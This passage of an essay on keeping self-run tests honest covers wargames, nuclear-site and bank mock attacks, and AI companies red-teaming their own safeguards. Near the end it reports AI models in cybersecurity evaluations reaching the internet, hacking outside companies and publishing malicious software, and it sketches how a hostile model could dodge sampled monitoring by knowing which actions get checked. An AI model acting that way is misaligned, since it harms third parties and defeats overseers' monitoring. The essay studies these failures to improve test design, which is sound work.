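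At the end of the game, Yamamoto asked what the carriers would do if an American fleet surprised them while their aircraft were away bombing Midway. An air officer replied with a motto that roughly means "we'll wipe them out". Yamamoto criticised the lack of a plan and ordered the carrier force to keep half of its level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes, but the force did not follow this order in the battle. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, the carriers' commander, had doubts about the whole operation but kept them to himself. Yamamoto had already rebuked him for timidity, and Nagumo said privately that he "would rather go to Midway and die than be branded a coward".

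The same navy had recently accepted bad results from wargames, so its culture is hard to blame. In September 1941 it wargamed its planned attack on Pearl Harbor against a red team under Captain Kanji Ogawa, who had observed the defence exercises there. Red's patrols found the attackers, and Red disrupted both waves and sank two carriers. The staff then changed the route and added a fast approach by night. In February 1942 a game about attacking the British in India went badly, and interest in the idea soon faded.

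By May the plan had much more support. The American air raid on Japan in April had united the army and navy behind the Midway operation, and the wargame was the last step before the Emperor approved it on 5 May. A game can still change a plan while its sponsors are debating it, but once they have agreed, a defeat for blue mainly threatens the timetable. This comparison rests on three games with incomplete records, so it can only suggest that timing made the difference.

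### Who puts pressure on the director

Ugaki answered to the man whose plan he was judging. *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, by Naval War College professor Downes-Martin (2014), explains why directors in such positions give way. It identifies three groups who can spoil a game: the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor who asked for the game. All three tend to interfere with the game's design, sometimes during play. Most have never been experts in designing games, and those who once were have usually lost the skill after years of managing other people. Success has made many of them overconfident, and some have a conflict of interest because they want a particular answer.

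He borrows three risk factors from the physicist David Goodstein, who found them in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The culprits thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and they worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment precisely. A major wargame can easily have all three. The sponsor believes in the concept, officers' careers depend on it, and no two groups of players will make the same decisions. This doesn't mean that most such games are fraudulent, since many honest scientists work under the same conditions.

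The cases Downes-Martin witnessed involve meddling more than fraud. In one, a superior and the sponsor's representative overruled the director and changed the design halfway through a major game. The analysts could no longer compare events before and after the change, and the sponsor lost information he needed. In another, a retired three-star officer redesigned a game while leading a team in it, which damaged the results for the serving four-star officer who had commissioned it.

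He recommends first that the director have no career stake in the result, that the sponsor not control the funding, and that the director's superiors promise support against interference. The director should also interview the sponsor in person and ask what the sponsor wants, why, why the sponsor doesn't have it yet, and when the sponsor is due to change jobs. Asking why the sponsor doesn't have it yet brings out hidden agendas and earlier failures. Asking about the job change shows how long the director has, because a game has little effect if its sponsor leaves before using the results. Senior players should join early and agree to play the game as designed. If one of them tries to change it anyway, the director should stop play and warn everyone of the likely damage.

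If the director's superiors then order the change, Downes-Martin says the director should make it and record who asked for it and how it affected the game. The record is valuable, but it doesn't undo the damage to the game. Much of the scheme therefore depends on a subordinate's courage, unless the funding and career protections are already in place.

### Poor games and rigged games

In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish bad games from dishonest ones. Their working group of experienced wargamers split into two teams, one asking what hinders well-intentioned games and the other how someone would design a game to deceive. The second team listed methods it could imagine, rather than frauds it had uncovered. They included leaving electronic warfare out of a game about missile targeting, putting a concept's advocates among the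 umpires, choosing players for their known biases, letting the sponsor lead blue, and omitting awkward events from the report.

The first team, studying honest games, also listed "Blue not allowed to fail" as a problem and observed that military organisations resist games that blue might lose. A protected blue side is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Motives can also be mixed. The group thought that the best-intentioned deceivers believe they are right and want to keep out anything that might contradict them. In *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012), an earlier version of his argument, Downes-Martin warned that a director who gives in may "satisfy the delusional or fit the plans of a puppet master". The director may not know which of the two is giving the orders.

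An outsider can learn more from how organisers report a ruling than from which side it favours. Organisers need to hide blue's defeat if they want to deceive, but not if they overruled it only to protect a training event. They may also leave a defeat out of the record through carelessness, so an omission is a reason to distrust the result but doesn't prove fraud.

Several of the group's remedies work against both problems. Downes-Martin and colleagues want an independent board to review the assumptions and the umpires' methods, and an outside archive that logs every change to the data. They would let sponsors play red, but never blue or umpire, which would give a sponsor a reason to look for the plan's faults. They also tell designers to keep a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions, so that the sponsor will accept the results, without letting those preconceptions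 drive the design. This advice is harder to follow, because a designer who is good at accommodating the sponsor's preconceptions will often let them drive the design.

### Oversight, from 2003 to now

Rubel doubted that designers could fix the problem themselves. In the essay that Weuve and colleagues reprint, he describes sponsors who settle the results in advance, invite hand-picked guests to discuss them, and still call the event a wargame. He thought this would continue as long as "large dollar procurement programs, organizational power and careers are at stake". He proposed that the Pentagon or, failing that, Congress appoint a "wargaming inspector general" to observe, criticise and report on major games. The sponsor's report would then no longer be the only account. The inspector would still struggle to follow everything because, as Rubel warned, large games with a free red team are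 very hard to observe.

Twenty years after Rubel wrote that, GAO's review of Pentagon wargaming, *Defense Analysis* (2023), found that no office was responsible for overseeing all of the department's games. Officials told GAO that organisations running games for their own leaders might avoid results that would embarrass them, and that contractors might design games to please a client and win more work. One command suspected that an aerospace company had used a game to promote equipment it was selling. A seller's interests differ somewhat from a sponsor's, because a seller may want blue to lose without the product and win with it.

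Some organisations are better protected from pressure by sponsors. The Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told GAO that their staff can resist it because staff and sponsors answer to different superiors. Federally funded research centres can refuse work that would compromise their objectivity. CNAS's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), a commentary from a Washington think tank, proposed a single centre for all the services, partly to reduce "institutional and personal bias". A joint centre might reduce loyalty to any one service, but it would still belong to the Department of Defense, whose plans it would test.

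These accounts describe pressure but don't measure its effects. Nobody could easily count how often blue wins, because the Pentagon does not require most organisations to put their results in its shared repository. In response to GAO, the department promised an independent assessment of who runs its games and what risks this creates, but it had provided no update by December 2025, according to GAO's running record of its recommendations. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have done what GAO asked on training and qualifications for wargamers, and the Naval War College introduced a two-week course in 2026. Training makes umpires and red players more competent without changing who employs them.

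### A company testing its own safeguards

The evidence above comes from armed forces, so applying it to AI companies requires inference. A company that tests its own safeguards sponsors the test, employs the red team and owns the blue side. Its managers probably believe that the safeguards work, and their careers may depend on releasing the model. These are two of Goodstein's three risk factors. The third, that results are hard to reproduce, is weaker here. A company can run the same attack on the same model a thousand times, which no navy can do with a wargame, although outsiders can't repeat the test without access to the model and the safeguards.

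A launch date would limit the red team's time, as a fixed length limits a military game. If the red team falls behind, managers can cut the search short and still describe the test as complete. They may also declare the safeguard validated because one team failed to break it. Staff could reject an attack as unrealistic because it violates an assumption the safeguard depends on, as the umpire did in the war game before Midway. A written adversary specification would help only if it did not contain the same assumption.

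One-sided correction may be the hardest of these pressures to notice. Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts and an automated grader marks 12 as successful. The company's engineers check those 12, find that four were not real successes, and report a rate of 8%. Nobody checks the other 88, which include six real successes that the grader missed, so the true rate is 14%. The engineers' corrections were all right, but they moved the reported rate further from the true one. Also checking a random sample of the attempts marked as failures would expose the problem.

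Other pressures would probably be weaker than in the armed forces. Engineers do not owe their managers the obedience that Ugaki owed Yamamoto, and they can change employers more easily. Companies also have a strong reason to want bad news early, because outsiders start attacking a public model as soon as it appears, while a navy may wait decades for a war to test its plans. This early test works best for safeguards against misuse by customers and is much less reliable for safeguards against a hostile model, which might wait months before attacking.

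## How have nuclear sites and banks kept mock attacks honest?

Nuclear sites and banks also test defences that they own, but they do so under an outside authority. Their tests can go wrong if the defenders find out what is coming. Suppose eight guards protect four buildings. They may put two guards at each building if they don't know which one the attackers want, but they can put all eight at the right one if someone tells them. Even a skilled and determined red team may then lose to a defence that no real intruder would meet.

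### The Y-12 tests

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for US nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. In 2003 a live test of its guards cost between $50,000 and $85,000, so the site simulated most attacks on a computer and used live tests to check some of the simulations.

On 26 June 2003 the site staged four mock attacks to gather realistic data for its security plan. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. Without that prediction, the wins would probably have looked like good news. The site manager became suspicious, began an inquiry, and asked the Department of Energy (DOE) inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, for help. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports the results.

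The inspectors found that two guards due to take part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this affected what they did or what they told others to do. When the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was under way. The guards were also not supposed to know the order of the attacks, but witnesses said word of it spread through the lower ranks after the first attack. The inspectors called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them.

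They did not show that the leak caused the wins. The simulations may have been too pessimistic, and the guards might have won anyway. The live test was supposed to show whether the simulations were too pessimistic, but after the leak it no longer could.

The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors to look for a longer pattern. Several said that managers had been giving guards secret details of the tests since the mid-1980s, a period in which several companies held the contract. The guards had supposedly learned which building and wall the red team would attack, what it was after, and whether it would stage a diversion. About three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, managers reportedly told them the exact number of attackers.

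Witnesses described cruder tricks too. A guard would follow the attackers while they toured the site to prepare. Managers would replace scheduled guards with better-prepared ones, or keep six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Both sides wore laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots, and some guards took out the batteries or smeared mud or Vaseline over the sensors so that nobody could "kill" them.

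The inspectors found this testimony credible and compelling, but they found no documents to support or refute it, and the witnesses knew of none. Witnesses named two employees of Wackenhut Services, the guard contractor since January 2000. Both denied leaking anything. They said the company concentrated its training on the site's most vulnerable areas, which the tests also targeted, so a guard who didn't know this might suspect a leak. This could explain why guards expected an attack on a particular building, but not how they knew the number of attackers, if the witnesses remembered that correctly. The evidence for the cruder tricks is stronger, because some of it came from the company's side. One of the two accused employees said that guards had tampered with the laser equipment years earlier, and a Wackenhut official had admitted to the department that the company had used standby guards.

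Wackenhut supplied the defenders and helped to plan the tests in detail, and its fee depended partly on the department's evaluation of its work. The inspector general recommended that the site's managers reconsider whether one contractor should both plan the tests and take part in them, and that they add controls to keep test information from the guards. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for Y-12, agreed.

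Nine years later, guards at Y-12 received another test in advance, this time a written one that was part of an inspection following a security breach in July 2012. The night before the test, an inspector noticed a copy in the patrol car of the officer escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces how it got there. The department had sent the test by encrypted email to "trusted agents", people allowed to see test material on condition that they protect it. A trusted agent at the company operating the site forwarded it to a manager at the guard company who was not a trusted agent. Within about a day, officers were circulating the questions and answers as a training aid. They all denied intending to cheat. The inspector general doubted them but had no direct evidence against them.

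The National Nuclear Security Administration and the inspector general disagreed about the cause. The agency blamed a contractor official for abusing the trusted-agent system. The inspector general accepted that this had happened but asked why a contractor had the test at all. Inspectors explained that federal officials at such sites often knew too little about guard work to review the questions, so the department had asked contractors to check a test of their own performance. This explanation is more useful to anyone designing a test, because an authority that lacks the expertise to write one has to consult the people who will take it, however carefully it words the secrecy agreement.

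### Wackenhut attacks the reactors

Civilian reactors have a different regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In its "force-on-force" exercises, mock attackers try to reach and destroy enough safety equipment to damage the reactor or its spent fuel. During the 1990s the NRC and the plants worked out the scenarios together, but the plants staffed both sides, as the NRC explained in a May 1999 letter. The attackers were guards from the plant being tested, guards from other plants, or police officers.

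Those attackers often won. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that defenders lost at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though owners had strengthened their security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and is a long-standing critic of the NRC. He wrongly says that the NRC supplied the attackers. They came from the defenders' own industry, which makes the result more interesting. The NRC ended the programme in the summer of 1998, under industry pressure by Lyman's account, and reinstated it in November after dissenting staff went to the press.

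After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC suspended the exercises for a review and ran pilot versions. The mock attackers in these pilots seemed to be trying their best, but some were poor at offensive tactics, so the NRC decided it needed a trained and consistent red team. The industry worried that a permanent team would become more capable than the "design basis threat", the adversary the NRC specifies for nuclear plants.

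The NRC's staff calculated that an in-house team would need 40 full-time employees, whom the agency could not hire and train by the October 2004 deadline. The Department of Energy had offered in writing in June 2003 to supply attackers, but the staff left the offer out of the options paper they sent to the commissioners. The commissioners chose to let the industry recruit a team to NRC standards. In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gave the contract to the Wackenhut Corporation, whose guards protected about half of the country's nuclear plants. The Y-12 report had criticised a Wackenhut subsidiary five months earlier.

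Members of Congress and campaigners objected that Wackenhut would be attacking its own guards, and one campaigner said it could easily "throw" an exercise. An NRC director and his staff also wondered whether Wackenhut would attack plants guarded by its competitors harder than those it guarded itself. That would have made its own guards look better, both because they faced a weaker attack and because their competitors faced a stronger one.

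In its reply to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, the regulator (NRC, 2004) said that it designed, ran and judged the exercises, and that its staff would promptly notice any attackers who were not performing rigorously. The industry had also made three promises. The attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of to the head of its nuclear guards. The attackers would come from all nuclear sites, including those guarded by competitors. And nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked.

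Because the NRC controlled the scenarios, Wackenhut could not choose to ignore a plant's weakest point. This control helped less against mock attackers who carried out a good plan badly on purpose, since observers then had to tell deliberate slowness from an honest mistake.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) found that the industry and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps to separate the attackers from the guards, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation. About a third of the attackers came from other security firms, and investigators who watched exercises at three plants saw no sign that anyone had leaked a scenario. But the three promises were voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them. A trade association official admitted that he could check only two of them, because he had to take the chief executive's word on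 who really managed the attackers. In March 2006 the manager responsible for keeping the two groups apart moved to another operations job at Wackenhut.

The same inquiry found that the NRC had given some contractors its exercise schedule three years ahead, without any operational need. A plant owner's employee, on loan to the trade association, may have passed on the date of an exercise at one of that owner's plants. The NRC normally told plants the date about ten weeks in advance, for safety and logistical reasons. Learning it earlier gives guards extra time to train, although a date reveals less than a scenario.

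GAO's auditors found more troubling lapses when they watched three inspections at two sites. In one, a plant employee made gestures during a safety check that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening (*Nuclear Power Plants*, 2006). In another, guards could see the attackers getting into position before the start. The attacks also tended to begin soon after the agreed period opened, so guards could guess roughly when to expect them. Such lapses don't require bad faith, since people have to walk the site before a mock gunfight to make sure it is safe, and any guard watching may learn something. The NRC revised its safety-check procedures in response.

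### The reactor programme now

Since 2005, US law has required the NRC to hold force-on-force exercises at least every three years and to mitigate, as far as it considers necessary, conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Guards now rarely lose these exercises, and in 2025 the NRC rated them effective in 30 of 33, ineffective in two and marginal in one, according to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. The 33 exercises took place across 18 inspections. In the marginal one, the attackers destroyed only some of what they needed to.

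The failure rate probably fell mostly because defences got stronger. The NRC made the attackers more numerous and better trained after 2001, and plants spent heavily to keep up. Even Lyman agrees that security has improved significantly since the 1990s.

NRC inspectors now spend a week at a plant studying its defences and designing an attack. The red team then has two weeks to plan and rehearse before the exercise. The industry still manages the attackers, with one team run by the trade association and another by the plant owners Entergy and NextEra. Advisers from US Special Operations Command, which has no stake in the plants, help to design the attacks and watch the red team for conflicts of interest. Since January 2026, each plant has faced one such exercise every three years, and the NRC also observes one exercise that the plant runs itself.

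In April 2026 the commissioners went further. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) lets plants take a larger part in writing the scenarios, subject to NRC approval. After the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running exercises and will instead observe a single exercise run by each plant. This is close to what the trade association had requested in July 2025. The NRC's own staff had recommended two NRC-run exercises per inspection in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack.

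The commissioners did accept the staff's proposal to stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective. The staff argued that these labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios, and that time-outs and simulated explosions could distort the results. These complaints are reasonable, since a plant that fears a bad rating has a motive to argue for an easier attack. But without ratings, outsiders will find it harder to notice if the attacks become easier. The staff acknowledged that the public might see less independence and accountability.

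The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compared the planned exercises to professional wrestling. The underlying concern is sound, although the comparison goes too far as a prediction because the NRC has until June 2028 to explain how it will manage the change. In a February 2026 background paper, the NRC listed three protections against conflicts of interest: independent attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios written by its inspectors. None of these applies when the NRC only observes a plant's exercise. The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if security declines, but much of the evidence of a decline would have to come from exercises the plants run themselves.

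### Europe's tests of banks

Surprise is central to how European regulators test banks. In 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing financial firms with simulated cyberattacks based on intelligence about real attackers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required firms that authorities select to undergo such tests, normally every three years. The European Commission adopted detailed technical rules in 2025, and the central bank revised TIBER-EU that year to match them. The red team attacks the bank's live systems, not a copy.

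Most of the bank's staff, including the blue team that defends its networks, do not know a test is under way. A small control team inside the bank manages the test in secret and shares the umpires' work with test managers from the authority. If an employee detects the attackers, the control team has to propose a way to continue without revealing the test. As a last resort, the authority can let the red team continue with the defenders' knowledge. A nuclear plant could not safely copy this secrecy, because guards with loaded weapons might mistake the mock attackers for real intruders and shoot them. For that reason, plants keep a second, fully armed guard force on duty during an exercise.

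The Act also separates the people who choose the attacks from those who carry them out. An intelligence provider from outside the bank studies who might attack it and how, then proposes scenarios. The control team selects at least three after considering the views of the authority's test managers. A team of testers then turns them into attacks. One company may supply both the intelligence and the testers if it keeps their staff apart. This separation makes it harder for testers to use only the attacks they find easiest, although the bank still has a say in which scenarios go forward.

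EU law requires banks it classes as significant to use external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves and is satisfied that they have avoided conflicts of interest, but they must bring in outsiders for every third test. When they use their own staff, the intelligence provider must still be external. These rules are stricter than the American ones for reactors, which let the industry manage the attackers for every test. However, European banks select and pay their testers, who may hope to be hired again.

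The active attack on a bank must last at least twelve weeks, whereas a reactor exercise is a single assault during a week of inspection. Twelve weeks is a compromise, because real attackers may spend many months inside a bank's network, but it gives the testers time to fail, learn and try another route. The length also makes it hard for the blue team to stay unusually alert throughout, even if someone suspects a test.

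When testers cannot advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative, the rules allow the control team to give them a "leg-up", meaning information or access. For example, if the testers have spent weeks failing to trick an employee into revealing a password, the control team might give them an ordinary employee's account. The test can then show whether the bank would notice an intruder with such an account, and whether that intruder could reach the payment system.

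This solves a problem that GAO noticed at the reactors. A force-on-force exercise ends when the guards stop the attackers, so if that happens at the fence, nobody learns how the guards inside would perform. Officials from the industry's trade association told GAO that the exercises would be more valuable if attackers could challenge each layer of defence in turn. The NRC said the idea was worth considering.

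If testers reach the payment system after a leg-up, such as being given an account, they have shown that the inner defences are weak, but not that an outsider could have got in. The test report therefore has to distinguish what the testers did alone from what they did with help. Otherwise the bank could dismiss a real weakness because the testers had help, or a reader could mistake an assisted attack for an unaided one.

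### Which of the safeguards work?

The American and European schemes share several safeguards, but the evidence for them varies widely. Much of the public evidence comes from American inspectors and auditors. Results of individual bank tests are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether twelve weeks of secret attacks find more weaknesses than a shorter or announced test would.

All of the schemes restrict who knows the plan. The cases at Y-12 and the reactors show that secrets leak even when people have agreed to protect them, but they provide much less evidence about how far a leak changes the result. The best evidence is the two attacks that the Y-12 guards were predicted to lose but won, though an error in the simulation could also explain those wins.

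Separating attackers from defenders has a strong rationale but little direct evidence behind it. Nobody showed that Wackenhut went easy on its own guards. The NRC's inspector general could have compared results at the plants Wackenhut guarded with results elsewhere, but reported no such comparison. The defeats of the 1990s suggest that attackers with ties to the defenders can still find serious weaknesses when a regulator helps choose the attacks, though independent attackers might have found more.

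Several schemes also try to ensure that they test the normal defence. Banks do this through secrecy. At reactors, the NRC limits the defenders to the number of guards in the plant's approved security plan, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) had urged it to continue doing. Wackenhut said it had introduced a similar rule at Y-12, starting each exercise with guards wherever they happened to be at a chosen moment. This safeguard hardly needs an experiment to justify it, because an exercise with seven extra guards doesn't test the site's normal defence.

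Laser equipment recorded who had shot whom, so participants no longer had to argue about it. At one reactor, it showed that guards were firing at attackers who were out of range, which the plant could correct through training. But someone has to analyze the record for it to help. The equipment Y-12 bought in 2000 could reconstruct each participant's movements and expose some kinds of tampering, yet nobody had done this for either of the two tests the inspectors reviewed.

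The clearest evidence supports giving outside officials the power to reject a result. At one of the inspections that GAO watched, attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two. Guards might have "killed" the attackers first in those two, which would have let the plant claim them as wins, but faulty laser equipment and volunteer referees with no security background made it impossible to tell. The NRC refused to accept that the defence had worked, kept inspectors at the plant until the owner had installed more equipment, and ordered another inspection. The owner told GAO that it spent $37 million on security in the next six months, and the guards then defended the site successfully. At Y-12 too, the leak came to light because an official with authority over the site questioned a result that made its guards look good.

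## Which limits on a red team are justified?

Every mock attack has limits. Attackers in a reactor drill fire lasers instead of bullets, and testers who break into a bank can't keep the money. Some limits rule out only attacks that a real adversary couldn't make either, while others rule out attacks it could make, which hides a real risk. Organisers need an adversary specification to tell them apart, but the people who write it may have reasons to describe a weak adversary.

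### The design basis threat

For US nuclear plants, the specification is the design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attack a plant must be able to withstand. It covers the number of attackers, their training, weapons and tactics, the size of a vehicle bomb, and any help from an insider. Mock attackers may use only the capabilities it describes, so it limits the test as well as the defence a plant must have.

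The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plants to defend against a defined threat, which it does not present as the worst possible attack. Since 1967 its rules have excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a phrase that officials wrote with Cuba in mind. The NRC also leaves defense against air attacks to the government.

GAO traced how the NRC revised the threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agency's threat assessment staff studied terrorist attacks around the world and sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected to several items. It argued that one weapon would make the plants' ballistic shielding obsolete, and that defending against another would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It also said some sites lacked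 the land to keep the proposed vehicle bomb at a safe distance. The staff cut the bomb to the size the institute had suggested and dropped several weapons. They kept the violent insider in the threat, although the institute estimated that extra personnel alone would cost $5 million per site per year.

The NRC's commissioners removed two more weapons in their final decision in April 2003. The staff had reported that one had been found in weapons caches in the United States, and that the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos and was easy to obtain. One commissioner thought these weapons were characteristic of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely, but wanted the staff to work out whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. A commissioner who wanted to keep both weapons said he supported one of them because defending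 against it was affordable.

NRC officials told GAO that the staff had changed the draft because of further analysis, not because the industry objected. The staff had consulted the industry during the analysis to save time after the attacks, and had since gone back to finishing the analysis before consulting. GAO did not show that industry pressure had altered the staff's judgement, but it noted that the staff had made changes the industry wanted when the intelligence had not changed. It recommended that a separate office collect the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for what private guards can't reasonably be expected to stop. The NRC replied that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, and that their voting record already explained their decisions. GAO had read that record and found that commissioners applied different criteria. In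 the memorandum announcing their decision, the commissioners gave no reason for removing the two weapons.

GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable for a private force. This seems right, since a power company can't be expected to repel an army. But the cost of a defence is not evidence about which weapons attackers have. If officials leave weapons out of their description of the attacker because defending against them is too expensive, a plant can pass its test and nobody will notice that a plausible attack is missing.

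It would be clearer to keep two lists, one of what a real adversary could do and one of what the defender must stop. Anything on only the first list is a known gap that somebody else has to cover or accept. An AI company might decide that catching a certain attack would make its model too slow to sell. It can accept that risk openly, but it shouldn't write in the specification that the model can't carry out the attack.

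### "They would never do that"

The NRC's staff used a screening process, which they began developing in 1999, to decide what attackers would plausibly do. They asked which groups had used a weapon or tactic, where, how often, and against what kind of target, and how easily terrorists could obtain the weapon. They also considered whether a weapon had appeared in a stable country or in a civil war, because terrorists would find it harder to stay hidden and supplied in the United States than in a civil war.

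Treating "a real adversary would never do that" as a hypothesis that needs evidence gave the staff some protection against pressure. When the industry objected to one weapon, the staff refused to drop it because terrorists had used it extensively since the 1970s. The commissioners later removed it.

However, the method depends heavily on precedent, so planners who use it tend to recognise a new kind of attack only after someone has tried it. A US Navy planner using it in 1940 would have left out kamikaze attacks. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the design basis threat after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant the same year. In 2003 its staff advised against including infiltration by air because they had found few cases of its use against fixed sites.

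Whether a limit is justified also depends on why the adversary supposedly wouldn't do something. If the attack wouldn't work, no ban is necessary, because a red team that tries it will fail. The commissioners reduced the weight of equipment each attacker could carry, partly because a heavy load might slow the attackers down. If it would, a sensible red team would carry less without a rule, provided the exercise made its members carry the real weight. If the adversary supposedly lacks the means, investigators can look for evidence that it has them. Claims that an attack would be out of character for the adversary are the hardest to check, as the dispute over red's use of sarin in 2002 showed, and they deserve the least trust when a safeguard's owner makes them.

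### What the attacker should know

Cryptographers settled a similar argument long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key, the short piece of secret information that users choose and can change. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Thousands of people may use a cipher machine, so its design will probably leak, and replacing it may take years, whereas few people know the key and they can change it within a day.

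By the same reasoning, a red team should know how a safeguard works and be free to mount an adaptive attack, which is one designed using that knowledge. The team should not receive secrets that the defender can realistically keep and replace. The NRC's specification partly follows this principle by giving the attackers help from a knowledgeable insider.

Suppose a company's staff check a random 10% of the actions that an AI model takes, and always recognise a harmful one when they check it. A hostile model that needs 20 harmful actions will escape notice with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It gains little from knowing that the rate is 10%, unless it can find a plan with fewer steps. If it knows *which* actions the staff will check, it can behave well during those and escape notice every time. The red team should therefore know the rate but not the selection. But if the real model could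 predict the selection or read it in a file, the red team should have it too.

Hiding the design often helps, because an attacker who has to guess will make mistakes. A developer can measure how much it helps by running the test twice, once with informed attackers and once with uninformed ones. If the informed attackers succeed 20% of the time and the uninformed ones 4%, secrecy is stopping four out of five of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But the developer could lose that protection in a day if someone published the design, or if a model came across it while working on the developer's code.

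### Attackers with too much power

Organisers can also limit a red team too little. Suppose realistic attackers defeat one safeguard 2% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the red team receives an administrator's password that switches off either one, it will succeed every time against both. The developer can't tell from this which safeguard is better, or whether last month's improvements made any difference. Staff may also stop taking the red team seriously and ignore it when it finds a realistic attack.

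The same test can be useful for learning what a corrupt administrator could do, but the developer would be wrong to treat the result as an estimate of the ordinary risk.

One way to avoid both errors is to raise the attacker's powers in steps and report the level at which the defence fails. The NRC approved a version of this in the mid-2000s. A plant that clearly won the first two of its three mock attacks could volunteer to face attackers stronger than the design basis threat in the third. A plant that loses only when the number of attackers doubles has a comfortable margin, unlike one that loses to a single extra attacker. Because the scheme was voluntary, confident plants were probably more likely to take part, so their results would have been a poor guide to the rest. The order of the steps still makes sense, because organisers learn how the defence performs against the expected attacker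 before they test it against a stronger one. The report has to keep these two results separate, as with the help that bank testers receive when they are stuck.

### Keeping the attack inside the test

Unlike a real intruder, a mock attacker must stay inside the test network, because people outside it have not agreed to take part. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed cases in which this limit had failed. These were capability tests, which measured how well models could hack, rather than tests of a safeguard. But the models were playing attackers, so an AI red team needs the same containment.

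On 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic searched its own records and reported three incidents on 30 July, then a fourth in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It found that in all four, the models had been working on exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic was most worried by the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and fifteen outside systems installed it.

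Other companies had used Irregular too. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular let a Meta model go online, where it exploited a flaw in another company's service. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Gemini stopped when it detected that it had reached real companies.

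The parties seem to have disagreed about what the limit was. Irregular said Gemini should not have been able to get online. But a source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically allowed internet access. If both sides had signed a specification, they might have found the disagreement before any model started work.

The prompts in Anthropic's four incidents also described the limit badly. They stated as a fact that the model had no internet access, which was false, and never listed the systems it was allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic suggested that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September it had changed its mind about the second point, concluding that the models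 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

Anthropic also tested how well a written rule restrains a model that is already misbehaving. It replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. It never stopped without one. A model that receives the rule at the start might obey it better than one that has already spent hours breaking it. Even so, 40% is far too low for organisers to rely on the wording of a prompt.

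Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several layers of protection that the company now asks outside testers to use. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each one. Testers should also confirm that the exercise is solvable, since a model with no legitimate way to finish is more likely to look for a way outside the exercise. Prompts should list what is in scope and state boundaries as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted area.

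These protections affect the result. Suppose a red-team model makes 100 attempts to defeat a safeguard. Ten succeed, 70 fail, and the monitor ends 20 because the model tried to leave the test network. Counting those 20 as failures gives a success rate of 10%, but it credits the safeguard with stopping runs that the monitor stopped. Leaving them out gives 12.5%. If all 20 would have succeeded against the real system, the rate would be 30%. Organisers should report the range from 10% to 30% and explain what stopped the 20 runs.

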